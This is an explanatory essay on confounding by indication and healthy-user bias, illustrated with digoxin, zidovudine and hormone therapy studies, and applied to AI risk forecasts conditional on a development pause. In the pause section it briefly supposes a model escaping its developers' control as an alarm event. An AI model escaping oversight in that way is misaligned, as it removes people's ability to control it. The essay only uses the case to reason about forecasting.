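# Confounding by Indication in Medicine and AI Risk Estimates Conditional on a Pause

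## What confounding by indication is, and how it could affect AI risk estimates

Confounding by indication is an error in medical research that arises when the reason for giving a treatment also affects how patients fare. Doctors tend to give a drug to the patients who need it most, and those patients are often the most likely to die. A study that only counts deaths can therefore find more among people who took the drug than among those who didn't, even though the drug helped. Researchers who took this result at face value might advise doctors to stop prescribing a drug that saves lives.

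Estimates of the risk from artificial intelligence may have a similar problem. Forecasters sometimes estimate how likely an AI catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems, would be if companies or governments paused AI development. If pauses mostly follow alarming evidence, a high estimate may reflect that evidence more than the effect of the pause. This is harder to check than confounding by indication in medicine, where researchers can often compare observational data with the results of a trial.

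### Indications, confounders and healthy users

An indication is a reason for giving a treatment, as high blood pressure is for drugs that lower it. According to *Confounding and indication for treatment in evaluation of drug treatment for hypertension*, a sensible doctor prescribes a drug only to patients who need it, starting with those who need it most. As a result, when researchers compare patients who took the drug with patients who didn't, the treated group was in worse health to begin with.

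A confounder is a third factor, such as how ill the patient is, that affects both the treatment and the outcome and so distorts estimates of the treatment's effect. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* (Ajabnoor, 2026), a guide for junior researchers, uses "confounding by indication" for cases where the reason for prescribing a drug, such as the severity of the disease, is itself associated with the outcome. This makes it hard to separate the drug's effect from the disease's. *Assessment and control for confounding by indication in observational studies* (1999) describes the drug as a "marker" for the condition that led the doctor to prescribe it.

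Doctors often start diabetics on insulin late in the disease, when heart attacks are already more likely, so insulin can look like a cause of heart attacks. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives this example and that of antidepressants, which can seem to cause suicidal thoughts because doctors prescribe them to people with severe depression. The heart drug digoxin and the HIV drug zidovudine have also looked harmful in similar crude comparisons.

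Healthy-user bias has the opposite effect, making a treatment look better than it is. People who take up a preventive treatment, or who keep taking their pills, tend to look after themselves in other ways, and would have done better than average even without the treatment. The benefits of their habits are then wrongly attributed to the treatment. *Healthy User and Related Biases in Observational Studies of Preventive Interventions* (Shrank, Patrick and Brookhart, 2011) describes a series of much-publicized studies that exaggerated the benefits of prevention and that randomized trials later contradicted. Hormone therapy after menopause is a famous case.

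Healthy-user bias makes a treatment look better than it is, while confounding by indication usually makes it look worse. The direction of the bias depends on which patients the doctors chose to treat. If surgeons keep a risky operation from their frailest patients, for example, the operation will look safer than it is. Catalog of Bias, an online reference on research errors, notes that confounding by indication can raise or lower the apparent risk, and Ajabnoor lists it as a source of both overestimates and underestimates.

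Both errors can turn up in studies of a single treatment. Doctors urge flu vaccination on people with chronic illnesses, which makes the vaccinated look worse. *How Do You Know Which Health Care Effectiveness Research You Can Trust?* describes the opposite problem, in which some studies compare health-conscious people who sought the vaccine with frail or severely ill people who went without it. *Assessment of the benefits of seasonal influenza vaccination* summarizes a review by Remschmidt and colleagues, who judged 19 of 23 flu vaccine studies to be at high risk of bias, 14 for confounding by indication, 2 for healthy-user bias and 3 for both. Even after statistical correction, the estimates for broad outcomes such as death from any cause remained prone to healthy-user bias.

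Epidemiologists have credited the term "confounding by indication" to Olli Miettinen, whose 1983 paper argued that researchers need randomization to study the intended effects of treatments. But Greenland and Neutra (1980) had already used it in *Control of confounding in the assessment of medical technology*. They also warned that no statistical routine can decide which variables are confounders, so the researcher has to know the subject. The problem persists. In *Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases*, Prada-Ramallal, Takkouche and Figueiras (2019) reviewed 117 articles on the faults of such studies and found that 38 mentioned confounding by indication.

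### A worked example

In an invented example, 1,000 patients have the same disease, 400 severely and 600 mildly. Doctors give a drug to 320 of the severe cases and 60 of the mild ones. Among the severe cases, 40% of patients on the drug die, compared with 50% of those not on it. Among the mild cases, the death rates are 5% with the drug and 10% without it.

| | On the drug | Not on the drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
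| Severe cases | 128 of 320 die (40%) | 40 of 80 die (50%) |
| Mild cases | 3 of 60 die (5%) | 54 of 540 die (10%) |
| All patients | 131 of 380 die (34.5%) | 94 of 620 die (15.2%) |

The drug lowers the death rate in both severe and mild cases, but in the bottom row the treated patients have a higher death rate than the untreated patients. The relative risk, which is the treated patients' risk of death divided by the untreated patients', is about 2.3. The treated group looks worse because severe cases make up 84% of the patients on the drug and only 13% of the rest, so the bottom row mostly compares severe illness with mild illness.

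We can estimate the drug's effect by comparing what would happen if all 1,000 patients took it with what would happen if none did. At the rates in the table, if everyone took it, 160 of the 400 severe cases and 30 of the 600 mild ones would die, a total of 190 deaths, or 19%. If nobody took it, 200 severe cases and 60 mild ones would die, or 26%. The relative risk is 0.73, and giving everyone the drug would save 70 lives. Researchers call this an adjusted estimate because it allows for known differences between the groups, and they call the comparison in the table's bottom row, which does not, a crude estimate.

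### Conditioning and intervening

The two sets of answers correspond to two kinds of probability, and most of the argument about AI pauses depends on the difference between them.

The conditional probability P(Y | X) is how likely Y is among the cases in which X happens, whatever made X happen. If Y is death and X is taking the drug, it is 34.5%. The interventional probability P(Y | do(X)) is how likely Y is if someone makes X happen regardless of the circumstances. In the same example, it is 19%. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

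Both numbers average the same two death rates, 40% and 5%. Only the weights differ. Writing z for severity, and summing over its two values:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z | X)

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z)

In the upper line, the weights are the shares of severe and mild cases among people who took the drug: 0.842 × 40% + 0.158 × 5% = 34.5%. In the lower line, which is the adjustment formula, they are the shares among all patients: 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 5% = 19%.

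Adjusting for z gives the right answer only under certain conditions, which *Causal and Probabilistic Reasoning*, a set of university course slides, states as the "backdoor criterion". The variables in z must not include anything that the treatment causes, and they must block every path between treatment and outcome that has an arrow pointing into the treatment. In plainer words, z must account for the common causes of treatment and outcome and leave out the treatment's consequences. Adjusting for severity is enough in the example because, by construction, nothing else about the patients affected both the prescription and the outcome. If the doctors had also considered age, and nobody had recorded it, adjusting for severity alone could still have given a wrong figure. Ajabnoor makes the same point about propensity scores, a popular method of adjustment that compares patients who had a similar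 chance of getting the drug but does not correct for unmeasured confounders. Adjusting for a consequence of the treatment, such as how ill the patients were after a month on the drug, would subtract part of the drug's effect.

An insurer who knows only that a customer takes this drug, and not how ill the customer is, should put the risk of death at 34.5%. But it would be a mistake to read that figure as the effect of the drug. The textbook *Causal Inference in Statistics* (2016) describes a University of Winnipeg study that found a correlation between heavy texting and "shallowness" in teenagers. Media outlets took this as proof that texting makes teenagers shallow, but shallow teenagers may like texting more, or something else may cause both.

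Randomization removes the problem because a coin toss decides who gets the drug, rather than the doctor's view of how ill the patient is. If 500 of the 1,000 patients get the drug by coin toss, each half has about 200 severe cases, and the death rates are about 19% and 26%.

Random assignment reliably balances groups only when they are large. Vandenbroucke (2002), in *The history of confounding*, recalls a diabetes trial, discussed in a 1971 paper by the statistician Jerome Cornfield, in which chance gave one group a better outlook from the start. *The role of causal criteria in causal inferences* quotes the epidemiologist Sander Greenland as saying that large enough groups can make severe confounding as unlikely as one likes.

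### The question about AI pauses

Here, a pause means a deliberate halt or slowdown of AI training, testing or release. Delays caused by a lack of chips or money do not count. The definition covers both a company holding back one model for two weeks and a treaty stopping the largest training runs everywhere for ten years. These cases differ so much that the word "pause" is nearly useless for estimating risk unless we specify who stops what, and for how long.

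A pause-conditional risk figure is a stated probability of AI catastrophe given that a pause happens. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 20% if governments halt the training of the largest models for a year, and at 10% if they do not. Governments might agree to such a halt only after something frightening, such as a model escaping its developers' control, and the 20% may be the forecaster's estimate for worlds in which that has already happened. So the forecaster need not think the halt would double the risk, and could even believe that it would lower the risk whether or not such an event has happened, just as the drug lowered the death rate among both severe and mild cases.

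The frightening event is an alarm, meaning evidence of danger that raises both the chance of a pause and the estimate of risk. It plays the same role as the patient's illness, except that severe illness kills people, whereas an alarm may only reveal an existing danger. Even then, if the hidden danger leads to both the alarm and the catastrophe, and governments pause because of the alarm, pauses will still be associated with catastrophe. Adjusting for the alarm will still block the path that connects them.

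"Risk given a pause" could describe either what a pause does or the kind of world in which one happens. In medicine, a crude count of patients gives P(Y | X), whatever the researcher hoped to measure. But a forecast is a judgment, and the wording of the condition does not determine which of the two the forecaster estimated. One person asked about "the risk if there is a pause" may picture the events that would lead up to it. Another may picture a pause added to the world as it is today, and so give an estimate closer to P(Y | do(X)).

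Which number is useful depends on who is asking. Someone who knows only that a pause has begun wants the conditional probability. A government deciding whether to order a pause needs to know how the pause would change the risk. If the alarm has already gone off, the government is like a doctor with a severely ill patient, who needs to compare that patient's 40% risk with treatment to the 50% risk without it.

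Alarm is only one possible confounder. Pauses may also be more likely where companies and governments can act together, an ability called coordination capacity below. A world with more of this capacity may be safer whether or not it pauses, because it would handle a dangerous model better. This is the counterpart of the healthy-user effect, and it would make pauses look more useful than they are. If both factors are at work, the estimate could be too high or too low, depending on which is stronger.

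In medicine, confounding by indication is confined to some outcomes. *Observational Research, Randomised Trials, and Two Views of Medical Science* contrasts the intended effects of a drug with its unexpected side effects. Doctors give more treatment to patients with a worse prognosis, which confounds estimates of the intended effects. But a doctor who prescribes ampicillin to someone who has never taken any kind of penicillin cannot foresee a rash, so the risk of a rash doesn't influence who gets the drug, and ordinary medical records are good enough for studying it. Preventing catastrophe is an intended effect of an AI pause, so it falls where the confounding is worst. Some side effects of a pause, such as lost income for the companies involved, may be easier to estimate.

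Pointing out possible confounding is not enough to dismiss a pause-conditional estimate. Vandenbroucke recounts the statistician R. A. Fisher's suggestion that some underlying constitution made people both smoke and develop lung cancer. In 1959 Cornfield and his colleagues replied that any such factor would need an even stronger effect on lung cancer than the tenfold difference it was meant to explain, and they challenged doubters to produce one. The same reasoning sets a minimum strength for any confounding behind the forecaster's 20% and 10%. If the pause had no effect and alarm explained the whole gap, catastrophe would have to be at least twice as likely after an alarm as without one, and alarms at least twice as common in worlds with a pause as in worlds without. If the pause lowers the risk, both ratios must be higher.

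## Drugs given to sicker patients: digoxin and zidovudine

Digoxin belongs to the digitalis glycosides, a family of compounds from the foxglove plant that the physician William Withering introduced into medicine around 1785. It makes a weak heart contract more strongly and slows a racing one. Doctors prescribe it for heart failure, in which the heart pumps too little blood, and for atrial fibrillation, an irregular and often rapid heartbeat.

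Doctors seldom prescribe digoxin first. Newer drugs have become the standard treatment, and doctors tend to add digoxin when a patient gets worse despite them. This makes studies of digoxin especially prone to confounding by indication.

### Digoxin's apparent harm in 52 studies

Ziff, Lane and colleagues (2015), in *Safety and efficacy of digoxin*, gathered 52 studies covering 621,845 patients and examined whether digoxin's apparent effect on deaths depended on study design. They pooled the results in four groups. The 95% confidence interval in the table is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If it includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect.

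| Type of analysis | Analyses | Patients | Relative risk of death on digoxin (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crude | 33 | 331,935 | 1.76 (1.57 to 1.97) |
| Adjusted for recorded differences | 22 | 245,049 | 1.61 (1.31 to 1.97) |
| Propensity-matched | 13 | 414,604 | 1.18 (1.09 to 1.26) |
| Randomized trials | 7 | 8,406 | 0.99 (0.93 to 1.05) |

In unadjusted studies, patients taking digoxin were 76% more likely to die than patients not taking it. Statistical adjustment reduced this difference slightly, matching removed most of it, and there was no difference in the randomized trials. Results were also similar across the trials but varied widely across the unadjusted studies.

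Patients given digoxin were sicker to begin with than those in the comparison groups. They were about two and a half years older on average, and their odds of having heart failure were more than four times as high. Their odds of taking diuretics, which drain the fluid that builds up when the heart fails, were three times as high. Their average ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat, was 33%, versus 42% in the comparison groups.

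Ziff and his colleagues then checked whether these differences could account for the deaths. If so, studies with more similar groups should show less harm, and they did. For every 10 percentage points by which diuretic use in the digoxin group exceeded that in the comparison group, the relative risk of death was about 1.19 times as high. For the same gap in diabetes, it was 1.58 times as high. Studies the reviewers had scored as more prone to bias also showed more harm.

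The fall from 1.76 to 0.99 makes the case for confounding look somewhat stronger than it is, because the four rows come from different sets of studies and different kinds of patients. All seven randomized trials enrolled people with heart failure. Many of the crude studies enrolled other populations, in which the crude relative risk was 2.61. Among patients with heart failure or atrial fibrillation, the relative risk still falls, but by less, from 1.33 in the crude data to 1.18 after matching and 0.99 in the trials. The adjusted row is also uncertain because it covers only studies that reported relative risks. The adjusted studies that reported hazard ratios (the rate at which one group dies at any given moment, divided by the rate in the other) averaged 1.17.

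### How propensity matching works

A propensity score is the probability that a patient would get the drug, given what was recorded about them before treatment. Researchers estimate it with a statistical model that predicts treatment without using the outcome. They then pair each treated patient with an untreated one who had a similar score, discard patients without a match, and compare deaths between the two matched groups.

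In the previous section's invented example of 1,000 patients, severe cases have a propensity score of 80% and mild cases a score of 10%. Matching treated to untreated patients with the same score gives 80 severe pairs, because only 80 severe cases went untreated, and 60 mild pairs, because only 60 mild cases were treated. At the example's death rates, 35 of the 140 matched patients on the drug die, compared with 46 of the 140 without it. The relative risk is 0.76, close to the adjusted 0.73 and far from the crude 2.3. However, 240 severely ill patients who took the drug are left out because they have no match, so the estimate applies to a somewhat different population from the one the doctors treated.

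Sauer, Nebeker and colleagues (2014), in *Methodological framework to identify possible adverse drug reactions using population-based administrative data*, applied the method to acetylcholinesterase inhibitors, which doctors prescribe for dementia. Two physicians who treated dementia patients independently chose the variables for the model, then settled their disagreements by discussion. The researchers matched 332 Utah Medicaid patients who started one of the drugs with untreated patients and checked that the two groups were similar on the recorded variables. Before matching, patients on the drugs died at about two-thirds the rate of untreated patients (hazard ratio 0.66). After matching, the apparent benefit disappeared (hazard ratio 1.07, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.54).

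The bias here ran in the opposite direction from digoxin's. Only 0.6% of the patients who started a dementia drug were in hospice care, compared with 3.2% of the untreated, presumably because doctors see little point in starting such a drug at the end of life. Doctors already knew that these drugs upset the stomach, but the hazard ratio for gastrointestinal episodes showed this only after matching, when it rose from 1.01 to 2.02.

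Matching still can't correct for what nobody recorded, such as a doctor prescribing digoxin because a patient looked grey and could no longer climb the stairs to the clinic. Epidemiologists call the error that remains after adjustment residual confounding, and digoxin offers an unusually direct way to see it.

### The DIG trial as a randomized and as an observational study

The Digitalis Investigation Group (DIG) trial, published in 1997, remains the largest randomized trial of digoxin. It enrolled 6,800 patients with heart failure, a normal heart rhythm and an ejection fraction of 45% or less, and followed them for about three years. According to the review *Digoxin Revisited*, 34.8% of the patients on digoxin died, compared with 35.1% of those on placebo. Digoxin did reduce hospital admissions for worsening heart failure, which occurred in 26.8% of the digoxin group and 34.7% of the placebo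 group.

But 44% of these patients had been taking digoxin before they joined. Their own doctors had prescribed it for the usual reasons, and the trial then randomly assigned them to continue or to switch to placebo. The same 6,800 people therefore allow two comparisons. One is the randomized comparison of digoxin with placebo. The other compares patients whom doctors had earlier chosen for digoxin with patients whom they had not, as an ordinary observational study would. Aguirre Dávila, Weber and colleagues (2019) made both comparisons in *Digoxin–mortality*. The death counts below come from slides by Aguirre Dávila (2025), *Observational vs. randomized analyses of digoxin-mortality in the DIG trial*.

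| | Assigned to digoxin | Assigned to placebo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Took digoxin before the trial | 596 of 1,498 died (39.8%) | 611 of 1,519 died (40.2%) |
| Did not take it before | 585 of 1,899 died (30.8%) | 583 of 1,884 died (30.9%) |

Each row compares patients randomly assigned to digoxin or placebo, and the death rates are almost identical. Within each column, the patients whose doctors had chosen digoxin for them before the trial died far more often than the others. The gap is as wide in the placebo column, where patients weren't taking the drug during the trial, as in the digoxin column.

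The researchers then adjusted for the recorded differences between earlier users and the rest, as a careful observational study would. The hazard ratio for death was still 1.22 (1.12 to 1.34), and in the placebo group alone it was 1.24 (1.10 to 1.40). For admission to hospital with heart failure it was 1.47. An analyst with only the observational data would have concluded that digoxin increases these admissions, although the randomized comparison in the same patients had shown that it prevents them.

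Patients who had been on digoxin before the trial had more signs and symptoms of advanced heart failure, lower ejection fractions and more diuretic use. Their illness is a much simpler explanation for the higher death rates in both arms of the top row than lasting damage from the earlier digoxin. In the bottom row, the 1,899 patients who began digoxin in the trial did no worse over about three years of follow-up than the 1,884 who got placebo. This makes lasting damage hard to believe, because it would have to come only from longer use, or only from digoxin taken outside the trial.

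*Residual confounding in observational studies* (Boorsma, Rienstra and colleagues, 2019), an editorial on the re-analysis, explains why adjustment failed even though the re-analysis corrected for 29 characteristics. When a patient deteriorates, doctors add drugs, and they identify the sicker patients by signs that no list of variables captures. Boorsma and colleagues also note that the re-analysis did not use propensity matching and that the only blood measurements it included were creatinine and potassium. They doubt that matching or further measurements would have changed the result, though they acknowledge that nobody knows what better blood markers of heart failure would have done.

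The DIG investigators examined their patients far more thoroughly than hospital registries or insurance databases do. Aguirre Dávila therefore thinks it implausible that weaker data could give a better estimate after adjustment, and argues that researchers should treat digoxin use in observational data as a sign of how ill the patient is. He suggests that if the DIG trial had not been done, doctors might already have abandoned the drug.

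### The dispute over atrial fibrillation, and the newer trials

*Digoxin Use and Adverse Outcomes in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, a meta-analysis, interprets the observational evidence differently. It found relative risks of death above 1 across a range of clinical subgroups, in both cohort studies and later analyses of trial data, and took this consistency as a sign that the association is valid. The argument has some merit, because Ziff and colleagues found no randomized evidence on deaths in atrial fibrillation, and a drug that is harmless in heart failure could still be harmful in another disease.

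*Reconsidering Digoxin in Atrial Fibrillation* describes four large analyses, of between 4,060 and 21,105 patients, that each found more deaths among patients taking digoxin. All four used data from randomized trials, but the trials had randomized other treatments. Doctors decided who got digoxin, and they gave it to patients with worse heart failure or more additional illnesses. Because the four analyses share this bias, their agreement is weaker evidence that digoxin itself is harmful. Ziff and colleagues also note that three analyses of one of these trials, AFFIRM, reached different conclusions about digoxin's safety.

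The bias may also reinforce itself. Cole, in *Trials are best, ignore the rest*, observes that many clinicians see digoxin as a last resort, a view that guidelines reflect, and suggests that the worrying observational studies may be one reason. If so, those studies helped push digoxin towards the sickest patients, and the patients taking it in later studies would have been even sicker.

Newer trials support the randomized evidence, with results more favorable to the drug than a neutral finding. *Digitoxin in Patients with Heart Failure and Reduced Ejection Fraction* (Bavendiek, Großhennig and colleagues, 2025) reports the DIGIT-HF trial of digitoxin, a close relative of digoxin. The investigators randomized 1,240 patients who were already receiving modern treatment, and analyzed 1,212. Over a median of three years, 39.5% of the digitoxin group died or were hospitalized for worsening heart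 failure, compared with 44.1% of the placebo group (hazard ratio 0.82, interval 0.69 to 0.98). The hazard ratio for death alone was 0.86 (interval 0.69 to 1.07), so the trial does not establish that digitoxin saves lives. It also enrolled far fewer patients than the 2,190 planned.

In May 2026 researchers from Groningen presented the DECISION trial, which tested low doses of digoxin itself in 1,001 patients. Patients on digoxin had 238 cardiovascular deaths and episodes of worsening heart failure, against 291 on placebo (European Society of Cardiology, 2026). The rate ratio of 0.81 is similar to the DIGIT-HF result, but its interval of 0.61 to 1.07 includes 1, which would mean no effect, and the result was negative by the trial's own standard.

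*Efficacy and Safety of Digitalis Glycosides in Heart Failure* (Damman, van Veldhuisen and Bauersachs, 2026) pooled three such trials, DIG, DIGIT-HF and DECISION, with 9,013 patients in total. The drugs cut the rate of first episodes of worsening heart failure by a quarter (hazard ratio 0.75, interval 0.69 to 0.81) but did not reduce deaths. Medical Dialogues' *Digitalis Glycosides May Reduce Worsening HF Events in HFmrEF and HFrEF* reports 1,224 cardiovascular deaths in each arm and no significant difference in deaths from all causes. Another trial, Dig-RHD, tested digoxin in India on patients with heart valves damaged by rheumatic fever. ReachMD reports a hazard ratio of 0.82 for death or new or worsening heart failure among 1,759 patients, with most of the difference again in heart failure rather than deaths.

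When DECISION ended, 587 patients stopped their tablets. Over the next six weeks, those coming off digoxin had many more cardiovascular deaths and heart failure episodes than those coming off placebo, with a ratio of 7.37 and a very wide interval (1.56 to 34.88). DIG took half of the earlier users off digoxin at the start, so withdrawal might explain part of their poor outcomes on placebo. It can't explain many of the deaths, since 39.8% of the earlier users who stayed on digoxin also died.

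### Zidovudine and a moving target

Zidovudine (AZT) was the first drug approved against HIV. Its main confounder was the CD4 count, which clinics measured routinely, whereas the severity of illness that confounded studies of digoxin was hard to record. HIV destroys CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell, and patients become more likely to develop AIDS and die as their count falls. Doctors used the count to decide when to start treatment, and from 1990 American guidance advised zidovudine for people whose count had dropped below 500 per cubic millimetre.

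In *Marginal structural models to estimate the causal effect of zidovudine on the survival of HIV-positive men*, Hernán, Brumback and Robins (2000) studied participants in the Multicenter AIDS Cohort Study, which examined gay and bisexual men in American cities every six months. They estimated the drug's effect on the death rate in three ways.

| Analysis | Hazard ratio for death on zidovudine (95% confidence interval) |
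| --- | --- |
| Crude | 3.6 (3.0 to 4.3) |
| Adjusted for CD4 count and other characteristics at the start of follow-up | 2.3 (1.9 to 2.8) |
| Weighted, to allow for later CD4 counts and other changes as well | 0.7 (0.6 to 1.0) |

The first number would mean that zidovudine is extremely harmful, and the second is little better. Only the third suggests that the drug helps. The first two are confounded by indication, because men took the drug in response to falling counts. Adjusting for the count at the start of follow-up removes only part of this confounding. A man whose count was healthy in the first year and collapsed in the third started zidovudine in the third, and his starting count doesn't explain why.

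Adjusting for the later CD4 counts too doesn't solve the problem. A later count is a reason for starting treatment, so the analysis has to adjust for it. But zidovudine raises the count, so the count is also a consequence of earlier treatment, and the analysis ought to leave it out. Epidemiologists call this time-varying confounding affected by earlier treatment. A series of AI alarms could have the same structure if a pause after one alarm changed the chance of the next.

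In a second invented example, doctors randomly choose 1,000 of 2,000 men with HIV to start the drug at a first visit. A year later, 30% of the men who started it have a low CD4 count, compared with 60% of the others. The first group stays on the drug, and doctors now also give it to 80% of the others with low counts and 10% of the others with high counts. Among men with low counts, 40% of those on the drug then die, compared with 50% of those off it. Among men with high counts, 5% of those on the drug die, compared with 10% of those off it.

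| At the second visit | On the drug | Not on the drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low CD4 count | 312 of 780 die (40%) | 60 of 120 die (50%) |
| High CD4 count | 37 of 740 die (5%) | 36 of 360 die (10%) |
| All men | 349 of 1,520 die (23.0%) | 96 of 480 die (20.0%) |

A doctor would want to compare the risk of death if everyone took the drug from the first visit with the risk if nobody ever took it. By construction, these risks are 15.5% and 34%. If nobody took it, 600 of every 1,000 men would have low counts and 300 of them would die, along with 40 of the 400 with high counts. The true relative risk is 0.46.

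The crude relative risk, in the bottom row of the table, is 1.15, so the drug looks harmful. Adjusting for the CD4 count at the second visit, by averaging the death rates in the upper rows over all 2,000 men, gives 20.75% with the drug and 28% without it, a relative risk of 0.74. This correctly shows a benefit, but only about half of the true one. The drug saved many men by keeping their CD4 counts up, and the adjusted analysis compares men with equal counts at the second visit, so it includes only the drug's effect after that visit.

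Real data have another distortion that the example leaves out. If two men have the same low count but one has been on zidovudine for a year, the treated man's disease is probably more aggressive in some unmeasured way, because the drug should have raised his count. Holding the count equal therefore compares treated men with worse disease to untreated men with milder disease, which makes the drug look worse than it is, even if the first treatment was assigned at random.

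### Inverse probability weighting

Hernán, Brumback and Robins dealt with this by using the CD4 count only to weight each man and leaving it out of the comparison of deaths. In this method, called inverse probability weighting, the analyst estimates at each visit the probability that a man would get the treatment he got, given his history up to then, and weights him by 1 divided by that probability. A man who got the usual treatment for people like him counts for little more than one person, while a man whose treatment was unusual for his condition counts for several, because he stands in for similar men who were treated differently.

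In the earlier example of severe and mild cases, severely ill patients had an 80% chance of getting the drug, so those who took it get a weight of 1.25. Those who didn't had a 20% chance of going without it and get a weight of 5. Mild cases get weights of 10 on the drug and 1.11 off it. After weighting, the 380 treated patients represent 400 severe and 600 mild cases, and so do the 620 untreated ones. Severity no longer predicts who took the drug, as if a coin toss had decided. The death rates are 19% on the drug and 26% off it, the same as with the adjustment formula.

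With a single decision, weighting and adjustment give the same answer. They part company when decisions repeat. A man's weight is then a product over his visits. Writing A for the treatment he got at visit k, and H for everything recorded about him before that decision, including his CD4 counts and earlier treatment:

W = 1 / [P(A₁ | H₁) × P(A₂ | H₂) × … × P(Aₖ | Hₖ)]

In the two-visit example, the coin toss left 1,000 men untreated at the first visit. At the second visit, doctors again left 120 men with low counts and 360 with high counts untreated. The men with low counts each had a 20% chance of going untreated, so each counts as 5 men. Those with high counts had a 90% chance, so each counts as 1.11. The weighted group contains 600 men with low counts and 400 with high counts, the same mix as if none of the 1,000 had ever taken the drug. Of these weighted men, 340 die, or 34%. The men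 who started the drug at the first visit all stayed on it, so they keep equal weights, and 155 of 1,000 die. The coin toss doubles everyone's weight, which does not affect the comparison. The relative risk is 0.46, the true value. The weighting does not hold the second CD4 count equal between the groups, so the estimate includes the benefit that came through it.

A few men with very improbable treatment histories can get weights so large that they dominate the analysis. To limit this, Hernán and his colleagues used stabilized weights, which replace the 1 on top of the fraction with the probability of the man's treatment given only his starting characteristics and earlier treatment. They then compared death rates in the weighted data using what they call a marginal structural model. "Marginal" means that the comparison covers the whole population rather than each CD4 count separately, and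 "structural" means that the model describes what treatment would cause.

The method depends on three conditions. For each kind of history, doctors must have treated some men and left others untreated. If they had given zidovudine to every man with a low count, there would be no untreated men with low counts to weight. The model for the probability of treatment must be about right. And, as with the adjustment formula, the history H must include every important common cause of treatment and death.

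### How the weighted estimate compares with the trials

Zidovudine was also tested in randomized trials, though none addressed quite the same question as the cohort study. Fischl, Richman and colleagues (1987), in *The Efficacy of Azidothymidine (AZT) in the Treatment of Patients with AIDS and AIDS-Related Complex*, randomized 282 patients who already had AIDS or serious symptoms of HIV infection. During the trial, 19 of the 137 patients on placebo died, compared with 1 of the 145 on zidovudine. This result is incompatible with zidovudine doubling or tripling the death rate in such patients.

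The benefit was smaller, or absent, for people who started early. The *Concorde* trial (Concorde Coordinating Committee, 1994) randomly assigned 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms to start zidovudine immediately or wait until their disease had progressed. After three years, 92% of the first group and 94% of the second were alive, a difference that chance could explain. The trial therefore measured the effect of starting early rather than later, whereas the cohort study estimated the effect of taking zidovudine compared with not taking it, among men at different stages of infection.

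A hazard ratio of 0.7 with an interval reaching 1.0 falls plausibly between a large short-term benefit in the very ill and no lasting benefit from an early start. The trials do not confirm that figure, but they show that 3.6 and 2.3 were wrong, at least for the sicker patients, and that weighting moved the estimate in the right direction. The evidence is weaker than for digoxin, where the DIG trial provided both randomized and observational estimates for the same people.

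### What the records held

Weighting would probably not have removed the confounding in the digoxin studies, because it relies on the same records as matching and regression. The zidovudine researchers, by contrast, had CD4 counts taken every six months, which doctors used in deciding whom to treat and which strongly predicted death. By Cornfield's rule, a confounder that produced the whole crude ratio of 3.6 would have to multiply the death rate by at least 3.6. Few things in medicine have that large an effect, but a very low CD4 count does.

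By the same rule, something quite minor could account for the ratio of 1.22 that remained in the DIG data after adjustment for 29 characteristics. A factor that raised the death rate by about a third, and was clearly more common among patients on digoxin, might explain most of it. Adjustment covers only the recorded reasons for prescribing digoxin, and doctors also had unrecorded ones. These could include how breathless the patient sounded, how quickly the patient had worsened since the last appointment, or a sense that the usual drugs had stopped working. *Cardiac glycosides in patients with heart failure and reduced ejection fraction*, a meta-analysis, excluded observational studies on the grounds that neither regression nor matching can fully remove the effect of giving digoxin to patients with more severe disease.

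## Hormone therapy: what the cohort studies and the randomized trials found

Hormone therapy after menopause looked protective partly because healthier women took it, the opposite of the bias that made digoxin look harmful when doctors gave it to sicker patients. But a re-analysis of the most influential hormone therapy study suggests that much of the error came from when the researchers began counting heart attacks.

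At menopause the ovaries stop making most of the body's estrogen. Hormone therapy replaces it, which relieves hot flashes and prevents bone loss. Women who still have a uterus also take a second hormone, a progestin, because estrogen on its own can cause cancer of the uterine lining. Women who have had a hysterectomy can take estrogen alone.

American prescriptions for hormone therapy rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992. According to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, this growth reflected both the known benefits of hormones and a newer belief that they had others. Several observational studies had found much less heart disease among users. In a 1998 meta-analysis, the relative risk was 0.70 for estrogen alone and 0.66 for estrogen plus progestin.

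### The Nurses' Health Study

The best known of these studies began in 1976, when 121,700 American nurses aged 30 to 55 filled in a questionnaire about their health and hormone use. They answered a new one every two years, and the researchers checked reported heart attacks against medical records.

Grodstein, Manson and colleagues (2000), in *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention*, reported on 70,533 postmenopausal women with no earlier heart disease, stroke or cancer. Over 20 years the women had 1,258 heart attacks and coronary deaths. The researchers compared women taking hormones at the start of each two-year period with women who had never taken them.

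| What the analysis adjusted for | Relative risk of a major coronary event, current users against never-users (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- |
| Age | 0.54 (0.46 to 0.62) |
| Age, weight, smoking, blood pressure and other heart risks | 0.61 (0.52 to 0.71) |
| All of these, plus diet, vitamins, aspirin and exercise | 0.64 (0.54 to 0.76) |

Adjustment moved the estimate only slightly towards 1, mostly because users were leaner and smoked less. The reduction appeared for both kinds of therapy, with a relative risk of 0.55 for estrogen alone and 0.64 for estrogen with progestin.

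Grodstein and colleagues knew that women who choose hormones might be healthier, but they gave reasons to doubt that this explained their result. Every participant was a registered nurse, with medical knowledge and access to care. Users and non-users differed little in diet, exercise or how often they had screening tests. The researchers found almost the same benefit when they looked only at nurses who saw a doctor regularly, or only at those with no risk factors for heart disease. They concluded that differences in lifestyle "probably" did not account for the benefit. Few observational studies can make such a good case against confounding, but a large trial contradicted the result within two years.

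### Three randomized trials

The first warning came from the Heart and Estrogen/progestin Replacement Study (HERS), which the hormone manufacturer Wyeth-Ayerst funded. The trial randomly assigned 2,763 women who already had heart disease, with an average age of 66.7, to combined therapy or placebo (Hulley, Grady and colleagues, 1998, *Randomized Trial of Estrogen Plus Progestin for Secondary Prevention*). Earlier observational studies of such women had found 35% to 80% fewer repeat events among hormone users.

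Over about four years, 172 women on hormones and 176 on placebo had a heart attack or died of heart disease. This is about 331 and 336 cases per 10,000 women a year, a relative hazard of 0.99 (0.80 to 1.22). The hormones improved the women's cholesterol, as expected, but made no overall difference to the rate of heart attacks and deaths from heart disease.

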